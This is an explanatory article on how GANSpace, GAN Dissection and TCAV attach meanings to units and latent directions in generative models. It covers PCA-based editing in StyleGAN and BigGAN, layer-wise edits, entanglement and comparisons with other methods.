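# GANSpace, GAN Dissection and TCAV: giving meanings to directions and units in generative models

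## What does it mean for a direction or unit to stand for something?

A generative neural network turns a list of numbers into an image, a passage of text or a three-dimensional shape. Along the way it computes many more numbers, layer by layer, and nobody assigns them meanings in advance. GANSpace, GAN Dissection and TCAV are three methods for attaching meanings afterwards, and they differ mainly in where the labels come from. In *GANSpace* (2020), Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues use a statistical procedure to find candidate directions, and a person names each one after seeing how it changes an image. *GAN Dissection* (2018), by Bau, Zhu and colleagues, takes its labels from a segmentation model, a separate network that marks which object each pixel belongs to. TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), by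 Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues. In TCAV, a user defines each concept by supplying examples of it.

GANSpace and GAN Dissection work on image generators. Kim and colleagues built TCAV for classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories, so findings about TCAV need some adapting before they apply to generators.

### How a GAN learns to make images

GANSpace and GAN Dissection both study the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. Training involves two networks. The generator $G$ takes a latent vector $z$, a list of random numbers, and computes an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training set and not from the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to counterfeiters and police, each side improving because the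 other does. Both networks share one objective, which the discriminator's training pushes up and the generator's training pushes down:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when $D$ gives real images $x$ a high probability, and the second is high when it gives generated images a low one. Training alternates between the two networks. The algorithm draws a batch of latent vectors and a batch of real images and adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise the objective. Then it draws new latent vectors and adjusts the generator's weights to lower it. Early in training, the generator's images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. The second term is then almost flat, so the generator learns little from it. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommend training the generator to maximize $\log D(G(z))$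 instead.

With unlimited capacity, the game ends when the generated images have exactly the same distribution as the training images and the discriminator can do no better than output ½ every time. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) lists ways real training can fail, such as mode collapse, in which the generator gives the same output for different latent vectors. When training succeeds, engineers discard the discriminator and keep the generator.

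The training objective has no term for trees, smiles or windows. If a number inside the generator tracks trees, it does so because that helped the generator make convincing pictures, and the network may not divide up the world the way people do.

### Three generators

A generator is a stack of layers. The first layers work on a coarse grid, later ones work on finer grids, and the last outputs the pixel colors. The numbers a layer produces for an image are its activations. Most layers in these networks are convolutional, and their activations form a set of small monochrome pictures called feature maps. Each feature map belongs to one channel of the layer, and each channel is a unit.

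Progressive GAN is the simplest of the three generators that matter here, because the latent vector enters only at the first layer. Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017), in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, started training on 4×4 images and added layers to the generator and discriminator until the output reached 1024×1024, so the generator learned large-scale structure before detail. Bau and colleagues point out that the later layers compute the image only from a given layer's activations, so those activations must contain whatever determines whether a tree appears, though the form in which they contain it is an open question.

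BigGAN takes a category, such as a breed of dog, and a latent vector, and generates an image of that category. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, fed the latent vector to several layers so that it could directly influence both coarse and fine features. The standard version splits the vector into chunks and sends one to each resolution. A deeper version, BigGAN-deep, sends the whole vector to each resolution.

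*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, which puts an eight-layer mapping network in front of the generator. This network converts the random vector $z$, of 512 numbers, into another vector $w$ of 512 numbers, in a space called W space. The generator starts from the same learned constant for every image, so all the control comes from $w$. At each of 18 layers, $w$ supplies a "style", which is a scale and an offset for every feature map. Before applying a style, the layer resets each feature map to zero mean and unit variance. This removes the scale and offset set by the previous style, so each style controls only one convolution before the next style replaces it.

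One can therefore feed different vectors to different layers. Karras and colleagues found that copying the coarsest styles from one face to another transferred the pose, face shape and eyeglasses. The middle styles transferred smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and the finest mostly transferred the color scheme. A layer-wise edit, which moves along a direction at only some layers, relies on the same separation.

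The mapping network also addresses a problem with the random input $z$. The distribution of $z$ is fixed in advance, and each combination of attributes has to take up a share of it that matches how often the combination appears in the training data. If the training set has no long-haired men, no region of the input space should produce one. The space has to bend around the gap, so moving in a straight line toward longer hair may also change apparent gender. Karras and colleagues argue that some entanglement, where one direction changes several concepts at once, is unavoidable in this space. The distribution over W space is not fixed, so training can straighten the space out.

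### Units and directions

Suppose a layer has only two units, so its activation for an image is a pair of numbers $(h_1, h_2)$. (A real layer has hundreds of units, each with a value at every position.) If $h_1$ gives the amount of tree in the picture and $h_2$ gives the brightness, each unit has its own meaning and we can label them separately.

Now suppose that the amount of tree is $h_1 + h_2$ and the brightness is $h_1 - h_2$. An image with activation (3, 1) has a tree amount of 4 and a brightness of 2. Adding the vector (1, 1) gives (4, 2), which raises the tree amount to 6 and leaves the brightness unchanged. So (1, 1) is a tree direction, although neither unit is a tree unit. Setting the first unit of the original activation to zero gives (0, 1), which lowers the tree amount to 1 and the brightness to −1. The network holds the same information as in the first case, but someone who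 inspects units one at a time will find tree and brightness mixed together in each.

A unit is thus a direction that runs along a single axis. Whether it is better to label units or other directions depends on how a network arranges its concepts, and researchers still disagree about that. Many of them moved from units to directions after finding units that responded to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example, a unit in an image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now argues that the field misread this evidence, and that most units in image and language models are understandable as they are.

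### Two ways to find a direction

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions without any labels. One collects many vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, subtracts their mean $\mu$, and looks for the unit-length direction along which they spread out most:

$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \big(v \cdot (x_i - \mu)\big)^2$$

The first principal component is the direction along which the data has the largest spread. The second has the largest spread among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. In the two-unit example, if brightness varies a lot between images and tree cover varies little and independently of brightness, the first component is the brightness direction (1, −1), scaled to unit length. If bright pictures also tend to have more trees, the first component blends the brightness and tree directions. PCA measures only variation, so one has to check whether a direction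 of large variation matches a human concept.

A linear classifier starts from labels. Given vectors from images with trees and vectors from images without, it finds weights $v$ and an offset $b$ such that $v \cdot x + b$ is, as far as possible, positive for the first group and negative for the second. The boundary between the groups is a flat surface, and $v$ is perpendicular to it, pointing towards the images with trees. Karras and colleagues used such classifiers to compare latent spaces. They generated 200,000 faces, labeled them automatically for 40 attributes such as male or female, and kept the half with the most confident labels for each attribute. They then measured how uncertain the labels remained once they knew which side of the boundary each image fell on. On their scale, where 1 is perfect separation, the input space of a traditional generator scored 10.78 and StyleGAN's W space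 3.79. A flat boundary in W space is therefore a fairly good but imperfect guide to such attributes. But finding a direction doesn't show that it stands for something, because a linear classifier always returns one, even, as Kim and colleagues warn, for a randomly chosen set of images.

### Arithmetic on faces

The idea that latent directions carry meaning took hold in image generation with *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015). They borrowed it from work on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands closest to "queen". In the face version, they take the latent vector for a man with glasses, subtract the vector for a man without glasses and add the vector for a woman without glasses. From the result, the generator produces an image of a woman with glasses. The tutorial *Generative Adversarial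 Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) reproduces this example.

Arithmetic on latent vectors did not work reliably with one image per concept. Radford and colleagues had to average the vectors of three images, presumably because each vector also encodes a pose, a hairstyle and a background, which averaging cancels out. They also made a "turn" vector from four averaged samples of faces looking left and right, and adding it to other latent vectors rotated the faces. The same arithmetic on raw pixels gave only noisy overlaps. These results were suggestive, but the evidence was a small set of pictures, with no count of how often the arithmetic failed.

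In an early experiment on units in the same paper, Radford and colleagues drew boxes by hand around 52 windows in generated bedrooms, fitted a linear classifier to tell activations inside the boxes from activations elsewhere, and removed all 200 feature maps with a positive weight. The generator then mostly stopped producing windows, either leaving them out or replacing them with doors or mirrors, and image quality dropped. This result raises the question of whether those 200 units were "window units".

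### Four claims behind one label

It depends on what the label is supposed to mean. Someone who writes "tree" next to a unit or a direction could be claiming any of these:

1. One can read the concept from it: its value shows whether, or how much, tree is in the image.
2. Changing it changes the amount of tree in the output.
3. Changing it changes nothing else.
4. It has this effect for every starting image.

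A unit can be useful for reading a concept but not for changing it, or the other way round. Imagine a generator of church pictures in which lawns and trees nearly always appear together. A unit that draws grass will predict trees quite well, but switching it off removes the grass and leaves the trees. Bau and colleagues make the general point that a unit may correlate with an object without causing it. The first unit in the two-unit layer above shows the reverse. Raising it adds trees, but its value is a poor guide to how much tree there is: it is 3 at both (3, 3) and (3, −3), where the amounts of tree are 6 and 0.

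*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares what makes a neuron in a language model fire with what the neuron contributes to the output. It describes one neuron that pushes the model towards the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when that neuron activates does not include "John".

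For generators, one can test the second claim directly. Zhou (2021), in *Interpreting Generative Adversarial Networks for Interactive Image Generation*, describes a procedure that fits a linear boundary in latent space for each of about a hundred attributes, moves sampled latent vectors across each boundary, and uses a second network to score the attribute before and after. Only boundaries with a large average rise in score count as reliable. But the average counts any fall as zero, so a direction that adds the attribute to half the images and removes it from the other half could still pass. A large average rise therefore supports the second claim but does not settle the fourth.

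The window experiment looks weakest on the third claim, since doors and mirrors appeared and quality fell. A direction that reads a concept perfectly can still change other things when it is used for editing. Let the amount of tree be $h_1 + h_2$ again, but let brightness now be $h_2$. The direction for reading trees is still (1, 1), but adding it also brightens the picture, and changing only the trees requires (1, 0) instead. Training a classifier to detect a concept does not select for the direction that edits it most cleanly.

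On the fourth claim, Härkönen and colleagues found a direction that adds wrinkles to adult faces but has no significant effect on a child's. Whether this counts against the label "wrinkles" is partly a matter of taste, since the lack of wrinkles on children may just reflect the training photographs. But the label describes the direction's effect on only some faces.

Nobody can fully verify the last two claims, because nobody can list everything else that might change or test every possible starting image. In practice, researchers check a sample of images against a list of attributes, and the claims hold to a degree. The second claim takes a different form in a classifier, because the output is a set of category scores rather than an image. TCAV measures whether a small step along the concept's direction raises the score for, say, "zebra". A higher score is evidence about the classifier's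 decision, but it doesn't show whether a similar direction in a generator would add stripes to a horse.

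## How does GANSpace find directions in a generator?

GANSpace needs only a trained generator, with no labels, second network or further training. It samples many latent vectors, runs PCA on the activations they produce early in the generator, and turns each principal component into a slider, which a person then tries out and names.

### The procedure for StyleGAN

For StyleGAN, Härkönen and colleagues run PCA in W space:

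1. Draw $N$ random latent vectors $z_1, \dots, z_N$.
2. Pass each one through the mapping network $M$, which gives $w_i = M(z_i)$.
3. Subtract the mean of the $w_i$ and run PCA. The components, in order of variance, become the columns of a matrix $V$.
4. To edit an image whose vector is $w$, choose a list of slider values $x$ and generate a new image from

$$w' = w + Vx$$

The list $x$ has one entry per component, and every entry starts at zero. Setting one entry to 2 and leaving the rest at zero adds twice that component to $w$.

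With a million samples, this takes about two minutes on a fairly powerful desktop computer. It is quick because the first three steps generate no images and use only the small mapping network and a form of PCA that processes the samples in batches.

A toy case shows what PCA does with attributes that tend to occur together. Suppose W space had only two coordinates, one for how far the head turns and one for the length of the hair, with this covariance matrix:

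$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each attribute has a variance of 5, and the covariance of 3 means that heads turned further tend to have longer hair. The principal components are the eigenvectors of $C$, the directions that $C$ stretches without rotating. Multiplying $C$ by (1, 1) gives (8, 8), and by (1, −1) gives (2, −2), so the eigenvalues, which are the variances along the two components, are 8 and 2. The (1, 1) component accounts for 8/10, or 80%, of the total variance, and it mixes the two attributes equally.

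A slider for the (1, 1) component adds 2 to both attributes for each standard deviation of movement. A slider for the (1, −1) component adds 1 to the head turn and subtracts 1 from the hair length. Each slider changes both attributes, but the user can still turn the head alone by moving the (1, 1) slider half a standard deviation and the (1, −1) slider a full one, which adds 2 to the head turn and nothing to the hair length. The head-turn direction is therefore a combination of the PCA components, not one of the components itself.

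### Why BigGAN needs an extra step

If the 3s in the covariance matrix were zeros, every direction would have a variance of 5 and PCA could not rank one above another. The distribution of the random input $z$ is likewise isotropic, meaning that it spreads equally in all directions, so running PCA on samples of $z$ would return arbitrary directions that depend on which samples were drawn.

StyleGAN avoids this problem because its mapping network learns to transform $z$ into an uneven distribution. *ContraFeat* (2022), a later method for finding directions, describes W space as highly anisotropic, with a small part of it accounting for almost all the variety in the images. BigGAN has no mapping network or W space, so Härkönen and colleagues run PCA on the activations of the first linear layer of BigGAN-deep, which is the first place where the distribution stops being isotropic. They found that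 this layer gave more useful controls than later layers did.

The components are now directions in the layer's activations. BigGAN also feeds the latent vector to its later layers, and editing the activations of one early layer would not change those inputs. The algorithm therefore has to map each component back to the latent space.

It does so by linear regression. Let $y_j$ be the activations that latent vector $z_j$ produces, $\mu$ their mean and $v$ one of the components. The image's coordinate on that component is $x_j = v \cdot (y_j - \mu)$. The algorithm looks for the latent direction $u$ that best predicts the latent vectors from these coordinates:

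$$u = \arg\min_u \sum_j \| u\,x_j - z_j \|^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sum_j x_j (u\,x_j - z_j) = 0$, and so

$$u = \frac{\sum_j x_j z_j}{\sum_j x_j^2}$$

This is a weighted sum of latent vectors. Vectors with a positive coordinate on the component get a positive weight, those with a negative coordinate get a negative weight, and parts of $z$ unrelated to the component tend to cancel out. For example, if the latent vectors (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) have coordinates 2, 2, −2 and −2, the numerator is (8, 0) and the denominator is 16, so $u$ is (0.5, 0). The second entry of $u$ is zero because the second number in the latent vectors is unrelated to the component.

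GANSpace draws a fresh set of latent vectors and fits the regression for all components at once. PCA coordinates are uncorrelated, so apart from sampling error this gives the same result as fitting each component separately. The resulting directions form a matrix $U$, and an edit is $z' = z + Ux$. The same procedure gave useful directions in Progressive GAN, which has no W space either.

The whole computation takes about 1.5 hours for BigGAN-deep, again with a million samples. In *GAN "Steerability" without optimization*, Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli (2020) report that it took 14 hours on their equipment and that the regression was the slowest stage.

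The sampling may not be necessary. A linear first layer computes $y = Az + b$, where $A$ and $b$ are fixed weights. Shen and Zhou (2020) point out in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* that adding a direction $n$ to $z$ then adds the same vector $An$ to $y$ for every image, so one can look for important directions in $A$ itself. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues did this in 327 milliseconds with a singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular latent directions that $A$ stretches the most.

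GANSpace's sampling, PCA and regression should give the same directions. If $A$ stretches a unit-length singular direction $r$ by a factor $s$, the image's coordinate on the matching component, measured from the mean, is $s\,(r \cdot z_j)$. For an isotropic $z$, the regression formula then gives $u = r/s$, which points the same way as $r$. GANSpace's BigGAN directions should therefore be perpendicular too. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues found that in practice they are not, presumably because of errors in the sampling or in the batch-by-batch PCA.

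Härkönen and colleagues computed components for one BigGAN category at a time, and in the cases they tested, the components were the same across categories. Linearity probably explains this too. If the category enters the first layer as one more term in the sum, it shifts all the activations by a constant, which PCA subtracts, so the components could hardly differ. A component's effect on the image can still vary, because later layers also depend on the category. Component 6, computed from images of huskies, zooms in or out in every category they tried, but a direction that makes the image bluer can mean winter in one category and nighttime in another.

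### Layer-wise edits

Most of the edits that Härkönen and colleagues show are layer-wise. They write $E(v_i, j\text{–}k)$ for moving along component $v_i$ at layers $j$ to $k$ only. They count both components and layers from zero, so $E(v_1, 0\text{–}2)$ applies the component with the second-largest variance to the first three layers. If $w_\ell$ is the vector that goes to layer $\ell$, then for a slider value $x$

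$$w_\ell' = \begin{cases} w_\ell + x\,v_i & \text{if } j \le \ell \le k \\ w_\ell & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the toy case, suppose that only layers 0 to 2 affect how far the head turns and only later layers affect the hair. Adding (1, 1) at layers 0 to 2 would then turn the head without changing the hair, even though (1, 1) mixes the two attributes. If the same layers controlled both attributes, no choice of layers would separate them.

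In the face model of StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN, applying component 1 at every layer turns the head but also changes how masculine or feminine the face looks. Applying it only at layers 0 to 2 gives what Härkönen and colleagues call a relatively pure rotation, with less change in gender expression and identity. Component 4 changes the lighting, but also age and hairstyle. Applying it only at layers 5 to 17, written $E(v_4, 5\text{–}17)$, removes most of the change in age and hairstyle.

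Later components produce narrower edits. $E(v_{10}, 7\text{–}8)$ controls hair color, and $E(v_{11}, 0\text{–}4)$ controls the height of the hair above the forehead.

BigGAN does not normally allow layer-wise edits because all its layers draw on the same latent vector. Härkönen and colleagues changed the code so that each layer can receive a different one, with no retraining. Swapping latent vectors partway through the network then has much the same effect as in StyleGAN. A swap at layer 1 changes a dog's pose, while a swap from layer 8 onwards changes only color and some texture. They judged BigGAN's controls to be more entangled than StyleGAN's, as might be expected, since BigGAN's training never mixed latent vectors in this way. They still found usable edits for the lushness of foliage, the time of day and cloud cover. PCA ranks BigGAN's components by how much they change the first layer,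 so a component's rank does not measure its effect when a user applies it only to later layers.

### From a slider to a name

The components are initially only numbered, but the code that Härkönen and colleagues released includes a viewer for naming them. The user chooses a model and a layer, and the program collects samples and computes the components. The user then drags a slider, watches the image change, and adjusts the first and last layer of the edit to try to make it change only one attribute. If that seems to work, the user names the edit and saves it to load later. This is how $E(v_{21}, 2\text{–}4)$ got the name "baldness" and $E(v_{57}, 7\text{–}9)$ got the name "white hair". Each name describes a component applied to a particular range of layers, so $v_{21}$ alone isn't a baldness direction.

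The slider values are in standard deviations, and the usable range depends on the component. Härkönen and colleagues report that the first ten or so components work well between −2 and 2, and that the image becomes unrealistic beyond that. The edit for the roundness of the face, $E(v_{37}, 0\text{–}4)$, however, works between −20 and 20. A component this late in the order has a small standard deviation, so twenty of them may not be a long way in W space.

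GANSpace offers far too many possible edits for anyone to look at them all. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper pointed out that the number grows with the square of the number of layers. A generator with 18 layers has 171 unbroken ranges of layers, so 512 components give 87,552 possible edits, and even the first 20 give 3,420. A second reviewer asked how many directions someone had looked at before finding the one labelled "glasses", and called the process manual, subjective and tedious. The paper's galleries are good evidence that clear edits exist, but they don't show what share of the possible edits are clear.

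*GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022) tested how people use principal components they had not picked out themselves. It had 138 people reproduce a target face with between one and ten unlabelled sliders, which controlled the top principal components of StyleGAN2's face model. Some setting of the sliders matched each target exactly. More sliders made the task significantly harder, and ten were already a challenge. Some sliders came with a strip of five preview images, which made people's actions more goal-directed but not faster or more accurate. Even with the previews, people did not always understand what a component did.

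Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LatentGandr*, gave 15 students a similar task with animal faces and eight components. They compared these sliders with their own tool, which divides the latent space into neighborhoods and runs PCA separately in each. The students matched the targets about equally well with both, but took longer with the neighborhood tool. They found both tools somewhat opaque. Some said that different sliders had overlapping effects, a few found sliders further down the list harder to interpret, and several suggestions for improvement included labels.

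Neither study let people limit a slider to certain layers, so both tested raw components rather than the edits that GANSpace's users name. Still, the results make it unlikely that the names are obvious from the sliders.

### What the components contain

In every model that Härkönen and colleagues explored, large changes in layout and viewpoint were confined to roughly the first 20 components. Later components changed details and overall appearance and mostly left the layout alone. What the components control depends on the training data. BigGAN's component 0 moves the object across the image, but the StyleGAN2 face model has no such component because the face is in the same position in all its training photographs. The only geometric change PCA found in that model was head rotation, which is within the first three components.

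Variance is also concentrated in the early components. In the face model, the first 100 of the 512 components hold 85% of the variance, the first 200 hold 92.5% and the first 400 hold 98.5%. With an isotropic distribution, 100 components would hold about 20%. To see what this means for the pictures, Härkönen and colleagues took random faces and discarded everything outside the first $K$ components:

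$$w \leftarrow V_K V_K^\top (w - \mu) + \mu$$

Here $V_K$ contains the first $K$ columns of $V$, and $\mu$ is the mean of the vectors in W space. With $K = 0$, every face becomes the average face. Nearly all the overall detail of each face is restored at $K = 100$, and the other 412 components only slightly adjust shape and tone.

Other researchers have used this concentration to narrow a search without having to name the components. *ContraFeat* looks for its directions only within the top components. *DragGANSpace* (Odendaal, Kaushik and Halverson, 2025) applies the idea to DragGAN, an editor in which the user drags a point in the picture to a new place and an optimizer searches for a latent vector that puts it there. In *DragGANSpace*, the optimizer adjusts between 64 and 512 principal coordinates instead of the full inputs to the layers. The benefit depended heavily on the optimizer's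 step size. When the first three layers were edited with the largest step size, using 256 components cut the average search from 44 steps to 19. With a medium step size, ordinary DragGAN needed 17 steps and was quicker than every PCA version. With the smallest, no PCA version finished within the limit of 150 steps.

Härkönen and colleagues also checked whether the components vary independently of one another. PCA makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker property. If $a$ is equally likely to be positive or negative and $b = a^2$, the two are uncorrelated even though $a$ determines $b$ completely. A measure that catches such cases is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one quantity reveals about another:

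$$I(a; b) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The mutual information between two quantities is zero when they are independent. When one determines the other, it equals the other's entropy, which is the total information in that quantity. Härkönen and colleagues took a million new samples from the face model, sorted each pair of coordinates into a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 bins, and computed the mutual information. It never exceeded 0.3 bits, while the entropies of single components ranged from 6.9 to 8.7 bits. So knowing one component gives at most about 4% of the information in another. The true figure may be lower, because a grid with as many bins as samples tends to overestimate mutual information.

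The values of each component also have a single-peaked distribution, close to a bell curve. Härkönen and colleagues had thought that W space might contain separate clusters, such as one for faces with glasses and one for faces without, but they found none. They suggest that a much simpler model could replace StyleGAN's mapping network by drawing each component's value separately and adding the components up.

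The independence result concerns how the vectors in W space are distributed, not what each component does to the picture. In the toy case, if the distribution is a two-dimensional bell curve, the (1, 1) and (1, −1) components are independent, yet each changes both the head and the hair.

### Would random directions do as well?

The most direct evidence that PCA contributes something is a comparison with random directions. Härkönen and colleagues take an image from StyleGAN2, hold its first 8 principal coordinates fixed, and randomize the other 504. The new images keep the original's pose and viewpoint but differ in appearance. Randomizing the first 8 and keeping the other 504 does roughly the opposite, although with faces the person's identity also changes. When they repeat the test with random directions instead of principal components, pose and appearance don't separate in this way.

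Part of that contrast follows from how much variance each set of directions accounts for. Eight random perpendicular directions account for 8/512 of the variance on average, or 1.6%, so fixing them leaves almost all of the variation in place. The first 8 principal components must account for at least 6.8%, since the first 100 account for 85%, and they probably account for a good deal more. Fixing these 8 components also fixes the pose, which is the interesting result because PCA does not guarantee it.

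But the result is about the 8 components as a group. Any other 8 perpendicular directions that span the same part of W space would pass the test equally well, because fixing the coordinates along one set also fixes them along the other. The test therefore supports the claim that these components together determine the pose, but not that component 1 is head rotation.

The reviewer who brought up the number of candidate edits also questioned whether the clear edits come from PCA at all. StyleGAN's layers already separate pose from facial features and color, as Karras and colleagues showed by copying styles between faces, so perhaps almost any direction would look meaningful once a person has limited it to the right layers. The reviewer wanted a comparison with random directions, or the plain coordinates of W space, using the same choice of layers. The submitted paper had none, and the reviewer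 still recommended rejection for this reason after Härkönen and colleagues replied. Another reviewer, who leaned towards acceptance, was no longer convinced that the PCA directions were meaningful but found the layer-wise editing interesting by itself.

Härkönen and colleagues argue that PCA puts the movement of the object and the camera into the first ten or so components, so the later ones are free of it, whereas nearly every random direction includes some movement. This is plausible and fits the fixed-coordinates test. The argument is weaker for edits at the later layers, which have little influence on pose whatever the direction. When an edit like hair color is applied at layers 7 and 8, the choice of layers could be the main reason the pose stays the same.

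## Does each GANSpace direction control one thing?

A GANSpace direction often controls more than one thing, and PCA gives no reason to expect otherwise. PCA only finds perpendicular, uncorrelated directions of large variance, and the components in the head-and-hair example met those conditions while mixing both attributes. The open questions are how much the named edits mix attributes in practice and whether choosing different directions would avoid it.

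### When two components have similar variance

PCA is also unstable when two components have nearly the same variance. Suppose two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. A finite sample will still show a small covariance $\delta$ between them by chance, and PCA then returns axes that are turned away from the true ones by an angle $\theta$, where

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\delta}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2}$$

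For bell-shaped data, $\delta$ is typically around $\sqrt{\lambda_1 \lambda_2 / N}$. With a million samples and variances of 8 and 2, $\theta$ is about 0.04 degrees. With variances of 5.01 and 4.99, $\theta$ is about 13 degrees, and a new sample would give a different angle.

The variance figures for GANSpace's face model suggest that late components may change when the PCA is repeated. Components 101 to 200 together hold 7.5% of the variance, and the next 200 hold 6%. If the decline is smooth, each component in this range has only about 0.6% less variance than the one before it, and directions estimated from a million samples would be off by roughly 9 degrees. The gaps are probably wider among the first few dozen components, which supply most of the named edits. A saved direction still works because its vector stays the same, but someone who repeats the PCA can't assume that a late component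 with the same number does the same thing.

### Side effects and failed edits

Härkönen and colleagues report several side effects, even with layer-wise edits. Making a car sportier tends to put it on an open road, while making it more of a family car tends to put it in woods or on a city street. Rotating a dog often opens its mouth. Pushing the edit for gender expression to its masculine extreme seems to put a microphone in front of the person.

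Other edits fail on some images. The wrinkles edit does little to a child's face, and the makeup and lipstick edits have little or no effect on male faces. Combining the edits for masculinity and age works in every case except a masculine child, which the generator does not produce.

These entangled changes may come from PCA or from the generator and its training photographs. Härkönen and colleagues lean towards the photographs. Car advertisements do show sports cars on open roads, and dogs may well have their mouths open more often in some poses than in others. Such a correlation can have two effects. It can make the attributes vary together in the latent space, so that PCA picks a blend even though a cleaner direction exists. Or it can leave the generator unable to produce the unusual combination, in which case no direction would help. Telling these apart requires looking for another direction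 in the same generator that changes one attribute without the other.

The masculine child looks more like the second case. The two edits use components 0 and 18, and the principal coordinates are nearly independent, so vectors that combine a masculine value of one with a childlike value of the other should occur about as often as chance predicts. The generator produces something other than a masculine child from these vectors. But Härkönen and colleagues tried only this pair of components, and another direction might work.

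The makeup edit is harder to classify because it applies component 0 at layer 8, and component 0 applied at every layer is the main control for gender expression. So "makeup" describes what a gender direction does at one layer. The edit fails on male faces, perhaps because few men in the photographs wear makeup, or perhaps because the direction was never specific to makeup.

Both problems also appear in recent work on other kinds of generator. *PCA-VAE* (2026) builds PCA into an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Lowering component 8 makes a face sadder and also more masculine, which the paper explains by attributes occurring together in the data. *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) applies PCA to the tokens (vectors) that represent a person's identity in a text-to-image model. PCA on all the tokens together gave smooth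 changes such as aging, but often mixed several parts of the face. PCA on one token at a time often gave more local controls, such as eye color, so some of the mixing in that model came from the choice of what to run PCA on. Both papers rely on example pictures for these findings.

Härkönen and colleagues also compared their edits with edits from supervised methods, which learn a direction from labels or from a target transformation. The results often looked alike. GANSpace's edits tended to be slightly more entangled, though one was less entangled, and in some cases both methods produced highly entangled edits. This is impressive for a method that uses no labels, but the comparison was visual, and they had found the matching edits by hand in their viewer. They had tens of thousands of possible edits to choose from, so a good match shows that GANSpace can produce a similar edit, but not that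 its components are usually as disentangled.

### Cleaner edits in the same generator

The best evidence that PCA causes some of the mixing comes from *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020). Wu and colleagues changed StyleGAN2's style values one at a time. These values come one step after $w$ in the network, and each scales a single feature map. A layer-wise GANSpace edit changes $w$, so it generally changes all the style values at the chosen layers.

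To compare side effects, they first moved each image far enough to produce the same change in a classifier's score for the target attribute $t$. Then they measured how much the scores for the $k$ other attributes had changed:

$$\text{mean-AD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \neq t} \frac{\Delta l_i}{\sigma(l_i)}\right]$$

AD stands for attribute dependency, $\Delta l_i$ is the change in the score for attribute $i$, and $\sigma(l_i)$ is the standard deviation of that score over many generated images. A lower AD is better. The test compared GANSpace, a supervised method and the single-channel method on gender, gray hair and lipstick, for which all three methods had a direction. The single-channel method had the lowest AD for each attribute at every edit strength.

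In the pictures, GANSpace's gray-hair edit also aged the rest of the face, and its lipstick edit lightened the skin. The single-channel edits appeared to change only the target. So this generator could turn hair gray without aging the face, and the aging came from the choice of direction. The supervised edits also had side effects, with gray hair bringing wrinkles and lipstick sometimes changing the person's identity. The test covered only three attributes, though, and it can only detect side effects for which there is a classifier.

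Wu and colleagues examined the 30 most promising channels for each of 26 attributes and found at least one single channel that worked as a control for 16 of them. They found none for the other 10, including "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". This is perhaps unsurprising for "young", which involves skin, hair and the shape of the face. In the face model, 31% of the channels that scale feature maps (1,871 of 6,048) acted consistently on one region, such as the hair or mouth, compared with 8% in the bedroom model.

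They also scored whole latent spaces for disentanglement and completeness, using 500,000 generated faces and classifiers for 31 attributes. A disentanglement score of 1 would mean each coordinate captures at most one attribute, and a completeness score of 1 would mean each attribute depends on at most one coordinate.

| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random input $z$ | 0.31 | 0.21 |
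| W space | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Style values | 0.75 | 0.87 |

The score for W space measures its plain coordinates, not GANSpace's components. Still, it suggests that single-attribute directions are hard to find in W space, whatever the method.

### Independent components and learned directions

In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) kept the latent vectors but tried replacing PCA with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent components and doesn't require them to be perpendicular. They tested it on StyleGAN2 and on a smaller GAN, both trained on faces.

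They applied one randomly chosen direction to each of 1,000 images and compared the edited images with the originals by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which uses a pretrained network to measure how different two sets of images are. For edit strengths between −3 and 3 on StyleGAN2, PCA scored 25.26, ICA with 20 components 25.48, and ICA with 100 components 20.13. ICA made almost no difference on the smaller GAN, where PCA scored 20.41 and the two versions of ICA scored 20.44 and 20.92.

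FID is a poor test of disentanglement because an edit that changed nothing would get a perfect score. Palaev and colleagues judged disentanglement by eye and found that 100 independent components gave cleaner and more varied edits than PCA. They give brightness as an example of a new direction, but Härkönen and colleagues had already named an edit for lightness and background (component 8 applied at layer 5), so at least some of the extra variety may depend on who was looking and at which layers.

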